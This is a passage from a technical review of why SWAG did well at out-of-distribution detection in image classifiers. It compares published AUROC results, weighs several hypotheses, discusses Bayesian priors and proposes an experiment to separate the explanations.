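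| *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* | ResNet-18 | OOD images | – | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Quint | Pre-activation ResNet-18 | Near OOD | – | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| | | Far OOD | – | 94.2% | 94.6% |

The deep ensemble beats SWAG by 0.2 to 3.8 points in every row that includes both. SWAG is also consistently worse at detecting CIFAR-100 than house numbers or scenes, as are most of the other methods.

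SWAG's advantage over an ordinary network is much less consistent. In four results on house numbers, SWAG ranges from 8.9 points better to 2.0 points worse. It did better in the two where the ordinary network scored below 90%, and worse in the two where it scored above 91%. This suggests that SWAG adds less when the ordinary network is already a good detector, but four results are too few to establish a pattern, and they include both versions of SWAG. Neither of the two recent tests includes an ordinary network, so they can't be used to check this.

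Results vary with the architecture even when one group runs all the tests. In URSABench, SWAG-Diagonal scored 1.6 points higher than the ordinary ResNet-50 but 2.0 points lower than the ordinary Wide ResNet. The borrowed settings may have suited one network better than the other.

The score used to detect out-of-distribution images can matter more than the method. In URSABench, replacing entropy with mutual information lowered SWAG-Diagonal's AUROC on house numbers by about three points for both networks. That drop is larger than SWAG's lead over any single-model method on near-OOD images in Quint's comparison. In tests by Mitros and colleagues, SWAG had the largest average gain with entropy or maximum probability as the score, but only the third largest with mutual information.

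The tests differ most in tuning. Maddox and colleagues collected about 140 iterates at a learning rate of 0.01 for the Wide ResNet, while Daxberger and colleagues collected 40 at 0.002. *VOLTA* (2026), another comparison on CIFAR-10, first trains the network with Adam instead of SGD, then collects SWAG's iterates over 20 epochs of SGD at 0.001. The learning rate affects the width of the Gaussian, so SWAG's distributions can differ greatly between papers, and a low AUROC may reflect the settings as much as the method.

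## Why SWAG may have led

Quint reports that SWAG outperformed the other existing single-model methods but does not test why, so the explanations below are hypotheses. Several could be true at once.

### Variation beyond the last layer

Last-layer Laplace (LLLA) varies only the weights that turn the network's final features f(x) into logits. The variance it gives to a logit is

f(x)ᵀ Σ f(x)

where Σ is the covariance of that logit's weights. Two images with the same features therefore always get the same uncertainty. CIFAR-100 contains tractors, for example. If the earlier layers respond mainly to a tractor's wheels and give it the features of a truck, LLLA will be as confident about the tractor as about a truck. Epinet shares this weakness to the extent that its added network relies on the same features. SWAG also varies the earlier weights, so its sampled networks can extract different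 features from the tractor.

If SWAG led because it covers all the weights, a Laplace approximation over all the weights should also beat the last-layer version (LLLA). Daxberger and colleagues compared many versions of the approximation and found that the last-layer version typically did better when they applied it to a trained network. They attribute this to less underfitting.

Quint's method, Perturb-and-Correct, also counts against the hypothesis in its simple form. It changes one hidden layer and adjusts the next, yet it had a higher AUROC than SWAG. It did best when the changed layer was in the last of the network's four stages. But changing a hidden layer still alters the features, which LLLA cannot do. Quint's test on ImageNet with a pretrained vision transformer suggests that this difference matters (the table gives the AUROC).

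| Method | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 73.52% | 86.04% |
| LLLA | 72.95% | 87.42% |
| Random changes to one hidden layer, no correction | 72.53% | 84.40% |
| Perturb-and-Correct | 76.49% | 87.89% |
| Mahalanobis | 78.82% | 92.55% |

Perturb-and-Correct operated inside the last transformer block and still beat LLLA by 3.5 points on near-OOD images. The evidence therefore fits a weaker hypothesis, that the features have to vary but varying one hidden layer may be enough.

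### Directions that training explored

SWAG may also gain from moving the weights in directions that do little harm on familiar images. Near a minimum, random changes with covariance Σ raise the expected training loss by about

½ tr(HΣ)

where H is the matrix of curvatures. Suppose there are two directions, with curvatures of 100 and 1. Noise with variance v in both raises the loss by 50.5v. If all the noise goes into the flat direction, its variance can be 101v for the same rise in loss. Larger changes leave more room for the networks to disagree on unfamiliar images, provided that those images are sensitive to the direction. SGD's path may show SWAG which directions are safe, although studies disagree on whether SGD spreads most where the loss is flat.

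This hypothesis predicts that SWAG will beat equal noise in every weight when both are tuned in the same way. Mehrtash, Abolmaesumi and colleagues (2020) tested equal noise in *PEP* (Parameter Ensembling by Perturbation). Their method adds independent Gaussian noise to a trained network's weights and averages the predictions of several noisy copies. They use the likelihood on validation data to choose a single standard deviation σ for the noise. As σ increases from zero, the likelihood of the averaged predictions rises to a peak and then falls sharply.

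Equal noise can improve predictions on familiar images. On ImageNet, it lowered DenseNet-169's NLL from 1.035 to 0.940, compared with 1.007 for temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, with a small network that misclassified a third of its test images, it lowered the NLL from 1.063 to 0.982, but temperature scaling and SWA reached 0.956 and 0.827.

Mehrtash and colleagues repeated the five-class CIFAR-10 test that Maddox and colleagues ran in 2019. Equal noise raised the separation between familiar and unfamiliar images from 0.47 to 0.72, but temperature scaling alone raised it to 0.71, so nearly all the gain could come from softer probabilities. In the original test, SWAG raised the separation slightly, while temperature scaling lowered it. We can't rank SWAG against equal noise from these results, because the ordinary network's separation was 0.47 in one paper and 3.14 in the other.

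Within the 2019 test, full SWAG did much better than SWAG-Diagonal, which supports the idea that the directions matter, although the measure is fragile.

In Quint's ImageNet test, random changes without the correction did worse than an ordinary network's maximum probability. This is weak evidence that undirected noise is harmful, because Quint chose the size of the changes for the corrected version. At half that size, the correction made almost no difference to accuracy, so smaller uncorrected changes might have done better.

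In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) also added random changes to a trained network. Averaging the resulting networks improved both accuracy and detection, but averaging independently trained networks improved them more.

The strongest evidence against this hypothesis comes from the simulated robots. Quint compared random directions with a deliberately chosen set, using Perturb-and-Correct on three robots. Random directions had the higher far-OOD AUROC with all five seeds. On Ant, a four-legged robot, they averaged 88%, compared with 47% for the chosen set. With the chosen directions, the changes in the hidden layer shrank more on unfamiliar data. A direction that is safe on familiar data may also have little effect on unfamiliar data, so following it would not help detect it.

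### The averaged weights

SWAG's samples are centred on the SWA average, which might itself be a better detector than an ordinary network. *Average of Pruning* (2023) gives some reason to expect this. It averages the weights from late in training, weighting every epoch equally, as SWA does. With several scores, the averaged network's OOD detection was more stable than the original network's. A more stable detector does not necessarily have a higher AUROC, though.

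In the 2019 five-class test, SWA, which uses the weight average without sampling, did worst of all the methods at detecting unfamiliar images. If the average explained SWAG's lead, SWA should have done about as well as SWAG.

More recent evidence comes from Shinohara and Aizawa (2026), in *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They start from trainable weight averaging (TWA), which saves the weights after every epoch and learns how much of each checkpoint to use:

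θ = α₁θ₁ + … + α_Mθ_M

TWA chooses the coefficients α to lower the classification loss on the training data. Shinohara and Aizawa trained networks on CIFAR-100 and compared TWA with 50 more epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the AUROC for a ResNet-50.

| Score | Method | House numbers | Textures | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Fine-tuning | 77.0% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
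| | TWA | 78.7% | 70.2% | 72.1% |
| Energy | Fine-tuning | 84.8% | 76.9% | 75.0% |
| | TWA | 83.5% | 71.2% | 74.2% |
| Mahalanobis | Fine-tuning | 71.2% | 86.6% | 51.5% |
| | TWA | 84.1% | 86.6% | 52.9% |

They also tested two other architectures with the first two scores. Across all three networks, TWA beat fine-tuning in only 5 of 18 results. Plots of the loss showed that TWA found a flatter region than fine-tuning, so flatness did not reliably improve detection.

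Shinohara and Aizawa suspect that one coefficient per checkpoint is too coarse. Earlier work had linked overconfidence on unfamiliar images to the largest component of a weight matrix, so they let training adjust this component separately in the final layer. When they scored images by maximum probability, the AUROC rose to 79.0%, 74.3% and 75.2% on the three collections. But with the Mahalanobis score, it fell from TWA's 84.1% to 66.3% on house numbers, so the best way to combine checkpoints depends on the score.

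The TWA tests make it unlikely that averaging weights generally improves detection, although TWA differs from SWA and the tests did not include near-OOD images. Quint's accuracy figures also don't suggest that the SWA average was an unusually good network. SWAG was slightly less accurate than the methods that started from an ordinary network, but sampling may have hidden a small gain in accuracy.

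### Averaging the predictions

Averaging many predictions may also have helped, because it removes confident mistakes however the networks were obtained. Suppose 45 of 50 sampled networks give an unfamiliar image a 99.9% probability of being a truck, and the other five give it a 99.9% probability of being a car. Each prediction has an entropy of about 0.008, but their average has an entropy of 0.33, so a few networks that disagree with the rest are enough to flag the image.

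Xia and Bouganis (2022) make this point more generally in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They treat OOD detection as a two-class problem, familiar versus unfamiliar, and an ensemble as an average of several different classifiers. They found that disagreement was not a good signal in itself. On some ImageNet-scale tests, an ensemble's mutual information, which measures disagreement, gave an FPR95 30–40% worse than the entropy of a single network. Averaging the networks' Energy scores improved detection further.

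A simple model shows why the deep ensemble would then beat SWAG. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images have Gaussian distributions with the same variance σ² and means that differ by δ. The AUROC is

Φ(δ / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. As in the earlier model of basins, averaging reduces the variance less when the networks' errors are more correlated. Suppose, with invented values, that one network has an AUROC of 90%. Fifty SWAG samples with a correlation of 0.95 raise it to 90.6%, while five independent networks with a correlation of 0.8 raise it to 91.9%. Networks from separate basins can therefore gain more from averaging even when there are far fewer of them.

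Fang and colleagues measured gains of a similar size with DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. With maximum probability as the score, an ensemble of four independent networks had an AUROC 1.4 to 2.0 points higher than a single network on each of four OOD datasets. The ensemble averaged logits instead of probabilities, so the benefit does not depend on averaging after the softmax.

But averaging alone cannot explain why SWAG beat LLLA, which also averaged 50 predictions. Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes, and LLLA's networks share all their features. This hypothesis therefore depends on one of the first two, which explain why SWAG's networks might differ in useful ways. SWAG's low accuracy also weakens the hypothesis, because averaging had no visible benefit on familiar images.

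### The comparison itself

The rest of the explanation may be how Quint set up the comparison. Quint left out several detectors with high published scores, and the choice of detectors affects which one leads. The dataset also matters, because Mahalanobis had the lowest near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 but the highest in Quint's ImageNet test, which did not include SWAG.

The choice of score may also have contributed to SWAG's lead. Quint names predictive entropy as the score for Perturb-and-Correct but does not specify one for SWAG. If some methods used a weaker score than others, that would explain part of the gap between them.

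Tuning by NLL could also favour SWAG indirectly, by narrowing LLLA's Gaussian. Quint chose LLLA's prior strength, which controls the Gaussian's width, by the NLL on familiar images. This may favour a narrow Gaussian, whose samples give nearly the same predictions on any input. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, Quint tuned only the epoch at which collection starts, so tuning could not directly narrow its Gaussian. In the robot tests, where Quint did tune the width of SWAG's Gaussian by NLL, SWAG detected unfamiliar data poorly. Nobody has tested whether the tuning caused the difference, and the two tasks differ in many other ways.

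There is evidence that the best settings for familiar data are not the best for OOD detection. When Quint allowed Perturb-and-Correct to lose up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet, its near-OOD AUROC was 75.59%, 76.49% and 77.27% respectively. Daxberger and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared two ways of estimating curvature for the Laplace approximation. One was better for OOD detection and the other for familiar data.

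Chance could also explain some of the lead, because each average comes from only three trained networks. If the runs are independent, Welch's method gives a 95% interval of about −0.9 to 3.0 points for SWAG's lead over LLLA on near-OOD images, and about −0.04 to 0.72 points for its lead over SCOD. The leads over ReAct with Energy, Epinet and Mahalanobis remain clear, with intervals that start at about 1.0, 1.5 and 1.7 points.

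Fang and colleagues show how much a detector's results can vary between training runs. They trained DenseNet-121 on ImageNet five times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy stayed between 74.25% and 74.46%. For RankFeat, a detector that removes the largest component of the features, the FPR95 on one collection of plant and animal images ranged from 46.6% to 84.7%. RankFeat clearly beat the Energy score on one of the five networks and lost badly on another. Maximum probability was much steadier, with an AUROC between 86.2% and 87.3%.

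### Would a better posterior help?

The case for SWAG as a Bayesian method assumes that a good approximation to the posterior will be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning dispute this in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021), arguing that even exact Bayesian inference detects OOD inputs well only if the prior over functions is suitable. A prior over weights implies a prior over functions because each setting of the weights defines a function.

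They begin with infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible. Such a network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, whose kernel k(x, x′) gives the prior covariance between the outputs for two inputs. In regression with noise variance σ², the posterior variance at a new input x is

k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(X, x)

where X stands for the training inputs, K contains their covariances with each other and I is the identity matrix. For a fixed kernel and noise level, the training labels do not affect this variance.

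This example has two training inputs, at −2 and 2, and a noise variance of 0.01. One prior allows only straight lines through the origin, f(x) = wx, where w has variance 1. The other uses the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which makes outputs strongly correlated only when their inputs are close. The table gives the exact posterior variance under each prior.

| New input | Straight-line prior | Local prior |
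|---|---|---|
| 2 (a training input) | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0 (between the training inputs) | 0 | 0.96 |
| 10 (far away) | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The straight-line prior has no uncertainty at 0, even though there are no training data nearby. A better approximation to its posterior would only match that lack of uncertainty more closely.

D'Angelo and Henning found that the kernels of common network architectures give uncertainties that do not reflect where the training data lie, and that the behaviour of finite networks is consistent with this. A related paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021), reached the same conclusion for finite networks sampled with HMC. D'Angelo and Henning also describe a trade-off, because generalising means being confident about inputs that were not in the training data. A prior that makes a network uncertain about everything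 new may therefore also make it worse at its main task.

One response to this criticism is empirical. The long HMC runs in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* produced networks that detected OOD inputs well, so ordinary priors do not always fail on image data. Another response largely accepts the criticism and changes the prior, but keeps the Bayesian approach. Liu and colleagues replace the output layer with a Gaussian process and limit how much the earlier layers can distort distances, so that uncertainty grows away from the training data.

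All of the explanations above could hold even if SWAG's Gaussian did not match the posterior, so a high AUROC is not evidence that it does.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would compare five detectors built from the same training runs: the ordinary SGD network, SWA, SWAG-Diagonal, last-layer SWAG and full SWAG. All five would use predictive entropy and set the temperature in the same way. The table adds a few useful variants.

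| Comparison | Result | Hypothesis it would support |
|---|---|---|
| SWA and the SGD network | SWA is better | The averaged weights help |
| Full and last-layer SWAG | Full SWAG is better | Variation in earlier layers helps |
| Full SWAG, SWAG-Diagonal and equal noise | Full SWAG is better | The directions of SGD's path help |
| SWAG with 1, 5 and 50 samples | AUROC rises with more samples | Averaging predictions helps |
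| LLLA with several widths | A wider Gaussian closes the gap | Tuning by NLL held LLLA back |

Last-layer SWAG would need no new fit, because the experimenter could fix the earlier weights at their SWA values and draw only the last-layer weights, using the matching part of SWAG's covariance. SWAG-Diagonal and equal noise need more care, because an effect of the noise's overall width could be mistaken for an effect of its direction. The experimenter should try several widths for each method and compare the methods at the same NLL on familiar images.

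Three training runs would be too few for the far-OOD results. If the variants came from separate runs and varied as much as Quint's SWAG did, detecting a one-point difference with 80% probability would take about 25 runs per variant. Building every variant from the same runs should reduce that number, because much of the variation between runs would cancel out. Even 25 runs would take only about 56 hours at Quint's training speed, plus the time to sample and test the networks.
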